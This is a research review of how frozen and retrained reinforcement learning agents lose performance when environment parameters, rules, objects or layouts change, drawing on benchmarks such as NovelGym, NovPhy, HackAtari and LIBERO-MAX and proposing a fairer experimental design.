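*When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why inferring a hidden value may add little, even when the inference works. They measured how much better a perfect predictor of the next state would do if it knew the hidden value as well as the current state and action. In one grid world, a hidden wind pushes the agent in a fixed direction. Knowing the wind improved prediction by 0.87 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits of information) when averaged evenly over the grid, but by only 0.08 at the positions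 the agent reached, largely because the agent's position was already evidence of the wind that had pushed it there. In another version, each action failed with a hidden probability of up to 0.9, and knowing that probability improved prediction by only about 0.06 nats wherever they measured it.

An experiment can therefore vary a number over a wide range without testing whether an agent can infer it. Smirnov and colleagues measured only one-step prediction under random actions and trained no policies, so their figures do not measure how much reward an agent would gain or lose.

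Comparisons between methods can also be misleading if the methods were trained on different ranges. *CARO* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, trains every method on the same ranges, including friction from 0.1 to 1.25, before testing heavier loads, unfamiliar ground and a sudden change of load while the robot walks. Any difference in the results should then come from how the methods adapt rather than from broader training.

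### Values far outside the training range

Röder and colleagues also tested how well inference works outside the training ranges. In the ball-and-cup task, agents trained with gravity from 4.9 to 14.7 and string lengths from 0.15 to 0.45. Inside those ranges, every method scored between 0.92 and 0.95. The harder tests reduced gravity to as little as 0.98 or raised it to as much as 19.6, with strings as short as 0.03 or as long as 0.6. Scores fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 in these tests.

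DALI scored 0.37, 88% better than Dreamer with domain randomisation alone but still a severe drop in performance. Two versions of Dreamer that received the true gravity and string length scored only 0.23 and 0.28 in the same test. Having the true values was not enough, because the agents had never trained with values like these. When only one of the two numbers was outside its training range, DALI scored 0.68.

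Scores fell much less for a simulated walking robot, from 0.94–0.97 to 0.70–0.78. Its gravity varied in the same way, and its motor strength, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training, went as low as 0.1 or as high as 2.0 in testing. With numerical observations instead of images, the best version of DALI beat domain randomisation by only 4%. Each score averages over many values, so the results for neither task show where the decline began or how abrupt it was.

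Extrapolating from a few training settings is still difficult in general. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) calls it impossible without enough structure or prior information, and gives known equations with uncertain parameters as an example of such structure. Boult's look-ahead CartPole agent had equations of this kind.

### Several values changing within one episode

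Most of these experiments hold the numbers fixed throughout an episode, which gives an agent time to work them out. Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, designed a harder test called Cataclysmic Cartpole. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and between steps 200 and 800 three things can change:

- The track tilts to an angle between −15 and 15 degrees.
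- The strength of the agent's push is multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 2.
- Friction in the pole's joint takes a value between 0 and 0.15.

Each change happens either suddenly or over many steps, and no sensor measures it. Tilting the track is especially awkward because the agent measures the pole's angle relative to the cart, so a reading of zero no longer means the pole is vertical.

Kelly and colleagues compared neural networks with short computer programs evolved by repeated mutation and selection. They trained the networks by random search, which tries random adjustments to the weights, because PPO had done much worse on their robot task. Their results therefore don't directly measure how standard deep reinforcement learning performs.

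Neither the networks nor the programs coped well with the changes after training only on ordinary CartPole. A network without memory scored below 800 when all three numbers could change at once, even after training on such changes. A score of about 800 means the agent kept the pole balanced for roughly as long as changes could occur. Networks with memory that had trained on the changes handled gradual ones about as well as the evolved programs did, and the best of these networks did better on the tilting track. When changes were sudden, the programs scored close to 1,000 on every task and the networks did significantly worse. The speed of a change mattered as well as its size, although the study does not show how scores fell as changes grew larger.

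The same methods produced a larger gap on a simulated Laikago, another four-legged robot. At a random moment in each ten-second episode, all the motors in one leg stopped working. This is a borderline case, since motor strength is a number, but at zero the actions that control the leg have no effect. The best evolved program reached an average reward of 570 and the best network 360, after up to a million training trials for each network. A reward below 400 for a given leg meant that most episodes ended in a fall. The network with memory fell whichever leg failed, and the one without memory could cope only with the loss of the back right leg. Both had trained on these failures, so training on this kind of change did not guarantee that a network would learn to handle it.

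Kelly and colleagues also tried to prepare agents for changes they had never experienced. They trained the agents on ordinary CartPole, but added shifting noise to the agents' pushes and hid the cart's position and the pole's angle. The evolved programs then averaged at least 700 on every gradually changing task, while the networks with memory could not adapt to all of them. Kelly and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

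## How much do trained agents lose when rules, objects or layouts change?

Trained agents have lost anywhere from none to all of their success when faced with structural novelties. One agent in a crafting game still succeeded 99% of the time after a chest of free materials appeared, but it never succeeded when trees could only be cut with an axe. Most test suites mix structural novelties with other kinds of changes, and some researchers measured their agents only after retraining, so the figures below don't all measure the same thing.

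### Grid and crafting worlds

In the *NovGrid* demonstration, a PPO agent in a six-by-six grid learned to open a door with one of two keys. The environment then changed so that the other key worked instead. Without further learning, the trained policy scored 0.0531, barely above the zero scored by an agent acting at random. The score rose to 0.22 after one episode of learning and eventually levelled off at about 0.8, lower than before the change.

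The shortest solution stays the same length, so the loss came from the policy and not from a harder task. However, this result covers only one agent and one of the 11 novelties that come with NovGrid.

*NovelGridworlds*, by Goel, Tatiya and colleagues, offers four crafting tasks with 12 novelties in each, but its learning agent was tested on only one task and three novelties. The agent had to collect three sticks and three strings and make a bow at a crafting table. After 1.8 million steps of PPO training, it succeeded 92% of the time. It then trained for about two million more steps under each novelty, so the results measure recovery, not the immediate drop.

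| Change | Kind | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The effects of the agent's five actions are shuffled | Structural | 80% |
| The outer walls turn to fire and kill the agent if it comes near | Structural | 0% |
| Breaking an object yields two pieces instead of one | Parametric | 29% |

The 80% is an average over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Eight perfect runs and two complete failures would produce that spread. Because the shuffle was random, some runs may have swapped only two actions. In runs where all five actions changed, the agent's total reward per episode fell to almost −150 before recovering.

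The extra pieces should have made the task quicker, but the agent finished fewer bows, even though its total reward rose. It earned 10 points for collecting an ingredient and 50 for finishing a bow, and Goel and colleagues suspect that it learned to hoard materials. Whether an agent seems to cope can therefore depend on whether the evaluator measures reward or success.

The zero for the fire walls is harder to interpret because Goel and colleagues say the task became quite hard, and they did not show that any other agent could solve it. They tested a planning agent, which works from a written description of the world, on a different novelty that put fences around objects. It reached its goal every time, but the cost of its actions rose by 16% to 82%, depending on the task. Some of that increase was unavoidable because fences make the task longer for any agent.

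They did not test the learning agent on new items such as the axe, because adding an item to its inputs was particularly difficult. NovelGym, a later test environment from the same group, avoids this problem by leaving spare places in the agent's inputs and list of actions. The task is to make a pogo stick in 13 steps, which include breaking a block of platinum, trading it for titanium and collecting rubber from a tree. After four million training steps, the agents succeeded every time.

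In NovelGym, Goel and colleagues measured success again as soon as each novelty appeared, before any retraining. They compared a PPO agent with a hybrid agent based on RAPid-Learn, which follows a plan and turns to reinforcement learning when an action fails. They averaged the results over ten runs.

| Novelty | What changes | PPO agent | Hybrid agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axe | The agent must select an axe before it can break a tree | 0% | 31% |
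| Fence | A breakable fence surrounds every tree | 0% | 59% |
| Fire | The crafting table is on fire until the agent puts it out with a bucket of water | 0% | 0% |
| Trader | The agent must stand one square away from a trader, not right next to it | 6% | 50% |
| Chest | A chest with all the ingredients appears | 99% | Not a novelty for this agent |

A PPO agent with an added curiosity reward performed almost the same as the plain one. All these changes are structural except the trader's, which is closer to parametric because it increases a required distance from one square to two. The chest is also structural, since it adds an object and an action, but an agent that ignores it loses nothing because the old way of making a pogo stick still works. The hybrid agent's plan never failed, so Goel and colleagues did not count the chest as a novelty for that agent.

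An agent that completes 12 of the task's 13 steps scores zero, the same as one that completes none. The agent starts the episode with the axe in its inventory, so the novelty adds only one action to a long routine, but any policy that doesn't select the axe will fail. The zeros show that the old routine no longer reached the goal, but the agent may still have known how to do most of the task.

The choice of novelties also affects the results. NovelGym classifies eight of its 12 novelties as detrimental, three as nuisances and one as beneficial. Its experiments cover four detrimental novelties and the beneficial one, but none of the nuisances, such as traders that wander or a wall that divides the world into two rooms. A novelty counts as detrimental if it hinders the agent, so large losses on those four were to be expected.

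### Physics puzzles

The Angry Birds levels in *NovPhy* combine eight novelties with five physical scenarios, such as rolling an object into a pig or making something fall on it. Two deep reinforcement learning agents, a deep Q-network (DQN) and one with an extra component for representing relations between objects, trained on the normal levels for each combination. Frozen versions of both then played 40 trials per combination, with 40 changed levels in each trial. The 47 human players had only four changed levels per trial.

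The table gives the average pass rate over all changed levels. The labels in the second column are based on the working definitions, not taken from NovPhy.

| Change | Kind | Frozen DQN | Frozen relational agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fan blows objects sideways | Structural | 6% | 7% | 73% |
| Round wooden blocks become magnetic | Structural | 10% | 8% | 58% |
| A storm begins once the first bird is dead | Structural | 27% | 29% | 66% |
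| An upward air current gets stronger | Parametric | 8% | 5% | 65% |
| The air current pushes down instead of up | Parametric | 8% | 4% | 59% |
| Gravity pulls upwards | Parametric | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| The slingshot moves to the other side | Parametric | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Pigs or blocks have a new colour | Observation change | 66% | 56% | 93% |

Only three of the eight are clearly structural, and the frozen agents passed between 6% and 29% of levels after those changes. NovPhy plots the pass rates from before each change but doesn't list the values, so the exact drop is unclear.

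NovPhy's level design also makes failure likely. In every changed level, the player cannot avoid the novelty's effects, and the paired normal level has a different solution, so a policy that repeats its old shots will usually fail. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can find a new solution, but it can't show how often a fan or a storm would matter in levels not designed around it.

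People could solve most of the levels. They did worst where the novelty called for very precise shots, as with the magnetic blocks, which suggests that some changes made the task harder for everyone. Unlike the frozen agents, though, the players could learn from one level to the next. When the DQN continued learning, its pass rate rose to 18% with the fan and 25% with the magnetic blocks, but was 24% in the storm, slightly lower than the frozen version's. People still did far better, even though the DQN had ten times as many changed levels to learn from and the experimenters told it when the novelty began.

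The zeros for reversed gravity and the moved slingshot came from a ready-made program that the learning agents used to calculate how to fire a bird at a chosen target. The program assumed normal gravity and the usual slingshot position, and none of the agents could correct it, so even those that continued learning scored 1% or less. With gravity reversed, an agent that fired at random passed 3% of the levels, more than any of the learning agents.

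### Simplified Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) changed Atari games in ways that should make them easier for people, or at least no harder. They did this to rule out harder tasks as an explanation for agents' failures. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in a game's memory while the game runs and has more than 224 variations of 33 games. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent normally follows the ball up and down, but HackAtari can hold the opponent still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent.

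The researchers tested six kinds of deep reinforcement learning agent on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained on the original games, typically for 200 million frames, and their policies were frozen. Volunteers recruited online also played 15 of the games and one variation of each. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the variation for 15 minutes.

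The table gives the average scores of two of the agents, PPO and IMPALA, and of the volunteers, before and after some of the changes. IMPALA learns from many copies of a game at once, and here it used a more complex network than most of the other agents.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent stops while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
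| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| River Raid: the player can shoot only at unavoidable obstacles | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Bank Heist: police cars constantly chase the player | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
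| Freeway: all the cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |

The first six changes are structural. Stopping the cars in Freeway is a parametric change because it only sets their speed to zero, and the new colours in Breakout are an observation change. Delfosse and colleagues call them all "structural simplifications", so their overall averages combine the three kinds.

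To compare games with different scoring systems, they subtract what a random player would score and then calculate the relative change:

$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

$M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the random player's score, in either the modified or the original game. A random player scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO's lead over the random player falls from 38.6 points in the original game to 5.6 in the modified one, a drop of 85%. The volunteers' lead rises from 5.4 points to 8.4, a gain of 55%.

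The percentages don't reflect how different PPO's and the volunteers' starting scores were. In the original Pong, PPO won easily and had almost no room to improve, while the volunteers lost badly. After the change, PPO played about as well as the volunteers had played the original game. PPO outscored the volunteers in 12 of the 15 original games in the human study, but in only two of the variations.

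The volunteers also had advantages over the agents. They always played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played it. The comparison is good evidence that most of the changed games remained playable, and it shows how poorly fixed policies handled them. It doesn't measure how a person with fixed habits would compare with a fixed policy, or how quickly the agents would have recovered with more training.

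The volunteers' scores fell in two games, so not every variation made the game easier for them. Bank Heist gained police cars that never stop chasing the player, although each robbery also earned more points. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, the volunteers' margin over random play shrank by 37%. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may have been tired or have learned routes that worked only in the old maze. PPO's margin shrank by 98%, so a harder maze is unlikely to explain all of its loss.

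Removing the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest also removes a source of points. In Kangaroo, the player scores by punching monkeys, picking fruit and reaching a lost baby kangaroo, and Delfosse and colleagues report that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. A policy that earned its points by fighting can no longer do so. But plenty of points were still available, since the volunteers scored about five times as much as before in both games.

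Some of the agents tested received the positions or outlines of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. The colour change in Breakout hardly affected most of these agents, and several also did well against the motionless Pong opponent. One of them scored 371 in Breakout before the colour change and 390 after it, but fell from 6,211 to 294 in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. So unfamiliar images explain PPO's collapse in Breakout, but an agent can recognise every object on the screen and still fail when the layout changes.

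The size of the losses also reflects how Delfosse and colleagues chose the games. For the human study, they picked variations where most agents did worse and where they expected people to do as well or better. PPO's score rose in one of those 15 variations and in five of the other 17. Some gains were large. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stood still, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106, although PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. The results show that trained agents can do worse when a game is made easier, but not how often this happens.

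IMPALA was the most robust of the deep agents, and its average score across the changed games was still higher than an expert human's. But it lost over half its performance in 10 of the 15 games in the human study.

### Robot policies

A robot's surroundings may change while it is already reaching for something. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 frozen policies that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. These policies learned mainly from recorded data and demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, so the results are evidence about trained policies in general.

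Each test case consists of two runs with the same task and starting state. In the first, nothing unusual happens. The second replays exactly the same actions until the arm comes close to a chosen object, and then one thing changes. Any difference in the outcome therefore arises after that moment. There are 8,000 such pairs, divided equally among eight kinds of change. Zhang and colleagues report the results in four groups:

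| Change | Kind | Success lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| An object appears in the arm's path | Structural | 1.8 to 8.3 |
| Five irrelevant objects appear, or the lighting or colours change | Structural (the objects) and observation changes | 1.2 to 16.2 |
| The target object or its destination moves | Parametric | 21.2 to 52.4 |
| The camera moves, or its images become noisy and partly blocked | Observation changes | 13.3 to 49.7 |

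The ranges run from the least affected policy to the most affected. Moving the target counts as a parametric change, like moving the goal in a grid world. Adding the obstacle is the clearest structural change, and it lowered the policies' performance by about 4.5 points on average. Zhang and colleagues placed the obstacle in the arm's approach area but tried to leave a workable route, so some policies may have succeeded without having to respond to it.

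The changes reduced success by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. SmolVLA's success rate fell the least, but it had little room to fall because the policy completed only 26.1% of its tasks when nothing changed. After the changes, SmolVLA failed 56.1% of the tasks it had previously completed, compared with 20.8% for MolmoAct2, the most successful policy. Each policy also succeeded in a small number of cases (between 147 and 329) only when something changed, which partly offset the failures in the average.

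The timing of a change also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested three policies with the camera in its new position from the start, and all three did worse than when it moved partway through the task, presumably because they had made useful progress before the move. X-VLA, for instance, succeeded 1.3% of the time when the camera started in the new position and 12.4% when it moved later. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with obstacles, so an obstacle present from the start could cause a larger or smaller loss than the one in the table.

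Many of these policies choose several actions at a time and carry them out before receiving a new image. After a change, the six policies with detailed records carried out, on average, between two and seven previously chosen actions before they received an image of the new scene. Zhang and colleagues varied how often four of the policies received new images, and at every setting success was at least 11 points lower when something changed, so this delay does not explain the whole loss.

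Zhang and colleagues paired the runs, which rules out bad luck before the change as a cause of the lost success. They chose the cases without looking at how any policy performed, but they chose the eight kinds of change by hand. Automatic checks confirmed that moved objects were stable, visible and within the workspace, but not that a robot could still finish every task. The researchers had not completed a planned human check when they published, so some of the lost success may come from tasks that had become much harder or impossible.

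## Are structural novelties worse when both kinds are compared directly?

Most published performance losses come from different agents, tasks and scoring rules, so comparing a structural result with a parametric one usually means comparing two different experiments. The few studies that test several kinds of change with the same design do not show that structural novelties are generally worse. The loss often depends more on whether the change makes the agent's usual choice wrong than on whether the novelty is structural or parametric.

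### Two forces in CartPole

Boult and colleagues tested their look-ahead CartPole agent while changing the strength of the push, normally 10, and a steady horizontal force on the cart, normally 0. They measured the agent's prediction error, averaged over 20 starting states, and the reward it earned.

In both cases, the prediction errors grew as the real value moved away from the one the agent assumed, but only the horizontal force reduced the reward across a wide range of values. The reward fell further as the gap between the real and assumed force grew.

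The agent's scoring rule explains the difference. For each push, the agent predicts the pole's angle $\varphi$ and angular velocity $\omega$ one step later, and picks the push that gives the lower value of $|\varphi + 0.005\,\omega|$. Let $c$ be the value of $\varphi + 0.005\,\omega$ with no push. A push one way adds $d$ and a push the other way subtracts it, so the agent compares $|c + d|$ with $|c - d|$. Which is smaller depends only on whether $c$ is positive or negative, so an agent that assumes a push of 10 when the real push is 20 has the wrong $d$ but still pushes the right way.

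A horizontal force changes $c$ instead. If the force shifts $c$ by $s$, the agent should choose its push by the sign of $c + s$. An agent that doesn't account for the force uses the sign of $c$, so it can push the wrong way when the pole is nearly balanced.

Boult's description of CartPole includes the horizontal force as a parameter set to 0, so both changes are parametric, but in the five-number description the horizontal force is a structural change. Depending on the description, the experiment could therefore support the claim that structural novelties are worse or show two parametric novelties with very different effects. It also involves only one pair of changes and an agent that did not learn its policy.

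### Three-dimensional CartPole

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* reports that doubling the push immediately reduced the reward of a planning agent with a fixed model by about 80–90% in a version of CartPole where the agent can push the cart in four directions. A likely reason is that this agent plans up to 200 steps ahead, so its errors about each push add up, whereas the look-ahead agent checks the pole again after every push.

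Changes to other parameters had very different effects. Making the cart ten times heavier cut the scores of deep Q-networks (DQNs) from near perfect to about 20%, and those of the planning agents to about 40%. Roughly doubling gravity did not significantly reduce the performance of the one planning agent tested, but a gravity of 80 made the task uncontrollable.

In *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) added balls that move around the arena and can hit the cart or pole. A separate team designed the novelties and kept them secret from the look-ahead agent's developers. The baseline was a DQN trained for 500,000 steps, which normally kept the pole up for about 80% of an episode. The evaluators ran 30 tests at each of three difficulty levels for four types of novelty.

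The table shows the share of each episode for which the agents kept the pole up after the change. The article gives examples of most types but does not list the exact novelties, so the second column is only a guide.

| Type | Examples | DQN: easy, medium, hard | DQN average | Look-ahead average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The number, size or stickiness of the balls | 0.67, 0.60, 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
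| Action | Balls aim at the cart instead of moving at random | 0.60, 0.47, 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Relation | The floor's tilt or friction | 0.75, 0.72, 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Interaction | Balls coordinate their movements | 0.79, 0.78, 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

If the examples are representative, balls that attack and balls that coordinate both follow new rules, so both are structural novelties. The DQN lost about 0.32 when the balls attacked and 0.02 when they coordinated. It lost an intermediate amount, about 0.08, under parametric changes in tilt or friction.

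Some of the loss from attacking balls was probably unavoidable. The look-ahead agent tries to avoid collisions, but fast balls could reach the cart before it moved out of the way, and the agent did no better than the DQN.

The difficulty levels do not make the types comparable either. The evaluators based them on how much the changed world differed from the original, but they used a different kind of dissimilarity for each type. The size of a medium change in how the balls behave therefore can't be compared with that of a medium change in friction. The scale is also hard to interpret within a type. According to the article, a smaller dissimilarity makes a novelty harder to detect, yet the look-ahead agent detected the hard action novelties after about 4 episodes and the easy ones after about 15.

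### Payoffs and poker rules

Kejriwal and colleagues tested 20 numerical changes in one game and five rule changes in another. The players followed fixed, hand-written strategies, so the results show how the changes affect unchanging behaviour but not how they affect deep reinforcement learning agents.

The numerical changes were to the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the normal game, each receives $R = 6$ if both cooperate and $P = 1$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $T = 10$ and the cooperator $S = 0$. Thirty strategies played one another for 100 rounds per pairing, first with these payoffs and then with each of the 20 alternatives. Every change is parametric because the players, choices and form of the rules stay the same.

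The measure of a change's impact is how much it alters the results of all the pairings, on average:

$$\mathrm{Impact} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq m} \big|A^{+}(i,m) - A^{-}(i,m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of strategies, and $A^{-}(i,m)$ and $A^{+}(i,m)$ are strategy $i$'s scores against strategy $m$ before and after the change. The two players' scores in any match add up to 1, so 0.5 means a tie.

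| Change | $T$ | $R$ | $P$ | $S$ | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Every payoff is 100 times larger | 1,000 | 600 | 100 | 0 | Minimal |
| New values in the same order | 1,000 | 60 | 6 | 0 | Minimal |
| $T$ and $S$ swap values | 0 | 6 | 1 | 10 | High |
| $S$ becomes the largest payoff | 1,110 | 6 | 1 | 15,200 | High |
| $T = S$ and $R = P$ | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | Moderate |

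Only three of the 20 changes kept the payoffs in their original order, and all three had minimal impact. Multiplying every payoff by 100 left the average scores identical. Swapping $T$ and $S$ changed no payoff by more than 10 but had a high impact.

The seven changes that made $S$ larger than $T$ were the only ones with a high impact. The two players' payoffs differ only when one cooperates and the other defects, so making $S$ larger than $T$ reverses which player scores more in those rounds. This helps explain why Tit-for-Tat, which copies its opponent's previous move, scored consistently across the changes. Over a match, it is the only defector in a round about as often as its opponent is, so the reversal makes little difference. The strategies that always cooperate or always defect varied the most, with average scores from about 0.35 to 0.65.

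In poker, ten strategies played 1,000 hands per pairing under each rule change, and each player's score was its final share of the money. Making players swap hands before showing their cards had an impact of about 0.09. Allowing them only to call or fold before the first shared cards appeared, and only to bet everything or fold afterward, had an impact of about 0.07. Shuffling the ranking of hands, shuffling the values of cards and removing all cards below 10 each had much less impact.

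Changing numbers looks worse than changing rules on these figures, but the two kinds of change were tested in different games, with different strategies and scoring methods. Many of the poker strategies also made little use of the rules that changed. One always called if it had enough money, and another acted at random. The random player had the highest average score across the novelties because, according to Kejriwal and colleagues, a strategy with no pattern is hard to disrupt. They also suggest that a larger set of poker novelties might include more disruptive ones.

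The scores measure how players do against each other, not how well they play the changed game. When $S$ is 15,200 and $T$ is 1,110, cooperating is the better way to beat an opponent, but defecting against a cooperator earns 1,110 instead of 6. In another version, players receive 60 each if they make the same choice and 20,000 each if they make different choices. Every match ends in a tie, so the scores cannot show that two players who always cooperate receive 60 each when they could receive 20,000.

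### Repainted houses

Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, tested how changes in appearance affect agents that navigate a house. They used five simulated houses and trained eight types of agent to reach an object, such as a bed or a fridge, with each agent learning from camera images in one house. They then changed one feature of that house at a time, keeping the floor plan, goal location and starting points the same, and tested the agents without further training.

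| Change | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Two to eight small objects added to existing surfaces | 94% |
| Different lighting | 92% |
| Different versions of objects other than the goal | 90% |
| Different sky | 89% |
| A different version of the goal object | 86% |
| Different materials on the walls, floors and ceilings | 66% |

Adding small objects is a structural change under the working definition, but it did not hurt performance because the objects were not in the way. The new surface materials, which are an observation change, did far more harm. They cut the PPO agent's success rate from 94% to 59%, and replacing the goal object cut it to 58%. The replacement objects also had different shapes, which changed the distance to the goal by up to half a metre.

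The size of the visual change did not reliably predict the drop in success. Replacing the goal object shifted the distribution of image brightness by only about 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, while new lighting shifted it by about 5 and left PPO's success at 95%. The effects of the separate changes were also not additive. PPO's drops from the separate changes totalled 94 percentage points, but its success fell by 64 points when all the changes were made together. For TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, the separate drops totalled 34 points and the combined drop was 45.

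The agents learned only one house and one goal location, and Srivastava and colleagues note that the agents may have used the surfaces to work out where they were. A policy trained in many houses might depend less on surfaces. The study still shows a problem with comparisons that use camera images. A new wall or object changes the view as well as the layout, so some of the performance loss from a structural novelty may come from its appearance.

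### No common unit of size

A fair comparison would pair each structural novelty with a parametric one of the same size, but there is no agreed way to match their sizes. Strengthening gravity by 10% has a clear meaning, for example, but making a door require two keys can't be expressed as a percentage change. Representation edit distance does not solve the problem, because its value depends on the language used to describe the environment.

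Prediction error can measure both kinds of change on one scale when the observations and actions stay the same. But in CartPole, it rose for both the stronger push and the horizontal force, so matching changes by prediction error could pair a harmless change with a harmful one. Bono and colleagues used the amount of noise in the transition probabilities as a distance between environments. Their scale also requires the states and actions to stay the same, and it cannot represent a new goal, because a new goal changes the rewards.

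Bisimulation metrics are more general because they compare both rewards and transitions. The usual form, applied to a state $s$ in one environment and a state $s'$ in another, is

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big(\big|R_1(s,a) - R_2(s',a)\big| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P_1(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P_2(\cdot \mid s',a)\big)\Big)$$

$W_d$ is the average distance, measured by $d$, between the possible next states when they are paired as closely as possible. The best achievable returns from $s$ and $s'$ differ by at most $d(s,s')$.

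This guarantee can be very loose. Suppose an agent has one action, which reaches a goal worth 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent in place to try again. A novelty lowers the probability to 0.7. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the distance between the starting states is about 0.44, but the expected return falls only from 0.999 to 0.996, because the agent still nearly always reaches the goal and the extra failures delay it only slightly.

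Environments with different actions are harder to compare. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that bisimulation metrics require both environments to have the same set of actions, whereas homomorphism metrics can handle different sets. After comparing individual states, researchers still have to combine the results into one distance between the environments. One option is the Hausdorff distance, which matches each state with its closest counterpart and takes the largest mismatch. An unusual state that the agent never visits could therefore determine the result.

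*A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) defines a metric for any pair of MDPs and proves tighter limits on how much performance a policy can lose when it moves from one to the other. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends such limits to MDPs with different sets of actions by mapping each old action to its closest new one.

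A trained agent has no such map when a novelty appears. If a novelty swaps the effects of the left and right pushes in CartPole, the distance after translation is zero, as it is with representation edit distance, but a frozen policy fails.

### Matching on regret or on the best score

Evaluators could instead compare novelties by their consequences. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* argues that a sound evaluation should separate an agent's performance from the difficulty of the novelty itself. Regret does this for performance by comparing the agent with the best policy for the changed environment. The following scores are invented:

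| Change | Old policy before | Old policy after | Best policy after | Drop in score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very strong wind | 200 | 40 | 60 | 160 | 20 |
| Blocks that can hit the pole | 200 | 120 | 190 | 80 | 70 |

The wind causes twice as large a drop in performance as the blocks, but mostly because it makes the task nearly impossible. A better policy could regain much more performance with the blocks than with the wind.

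Regret is better used to measure the effects of novelties than to match structural novelties with parametric ones. If evaluators chose novelties of both kinds that caused a frozen policy the same regret, they could not test which kind does more immediate damage, because they would have made the damage equal. They could still test which kind agents recover from faster.

To compare the immediate drop in performance, it makes more sense to match novelties on the best achievable score, because that doesn't depend on the old policy. Two novelties that each allow a best score of 190 can still differ in how much of the old policy has to change, so evaluators should also record how often the old best action is no longer best.

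Nikonova and colleagues combine two similar components in their difficulty score for Angry Birds, and the score was wrong for some novelties. One they rated easy lowered the pass rate by 13 percentage points, while one they rated medium lowered it by only 2. A single score also can't distinguish novelties that make the task harder from those that just change its solution. A comparison of structural and parametric changes would need to measure those two effects separately.

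The best achievable score is difficult to find because, as Nikonova and colleagues point out, an optimal agent may be hard to obtain. Evaluators can estimate this score by training new agents in the changed environment, but those agents may not learn the best policy. In some of the noisy games that Bono and colleagues tested, agents trained in the original game outscored those trained in the noisy one. Small grid worlds avoid this problem because a computer can calculate the best policy exactly.

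### What a decisive experiment would need

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) offer a useful example in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, although they studied language-model agents that type commands into a computer, not deep reinforcement learning agents. Their software examines successful solutions to a task to find a feature of the environment they relied on, such as permission to write to a folder. It then changes that feature and writes an adapted solution. It keeps the new task only if the original solution fails, the adapted one works and a capable model succeeds at least once.

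Seven models attempted each task five times, with and without the change. On the set with the most tasks, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. The models also attempted the changed tasks with an instruction that stated what had changed but not what to do about it. The instruction recovered 71.7% of the lost success on average, so most of the loss did not occur simply because the changed tasks were harder to carry out.

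A test of structural and parametric novelties could borrow the paired tasks and the check that each one has a solution, but it should drop the rule that the original solution must fail, because that rule excludes every harmless change. *NovPhy* has the same limitation. Its frozen DQN did about equally badly with a new fan and with a stronger air current, but this comparison used only levels designed to make each change matter.

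It would be best to start with an environment small enough to solve exactly, such as a grid world with keys, doors and slippery floors. Researchers would publish its description, label the possible changes as structural or parametric, and draw changes of both kinds at random before testing any trained agent. They would then calculate the best possible score after each change and how often the old best action had become wrong, and compare structural and parametric changes that were similar on both measures. Comparing the two kinds without matching them would also show which does more damage on average among the changes drawn.

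Researchers should test the same trained agents on every change and report the range of conditions the agents were trained on. Testing a frozen copy of each agent would measure the immediate drop in performance, while letting another copy continue learning for a fixed number of steps would measure recovery. If the agents use images, researchers should also test changes that alter only appearance, to estimate how much of the drop comes from an unfamiliar view.

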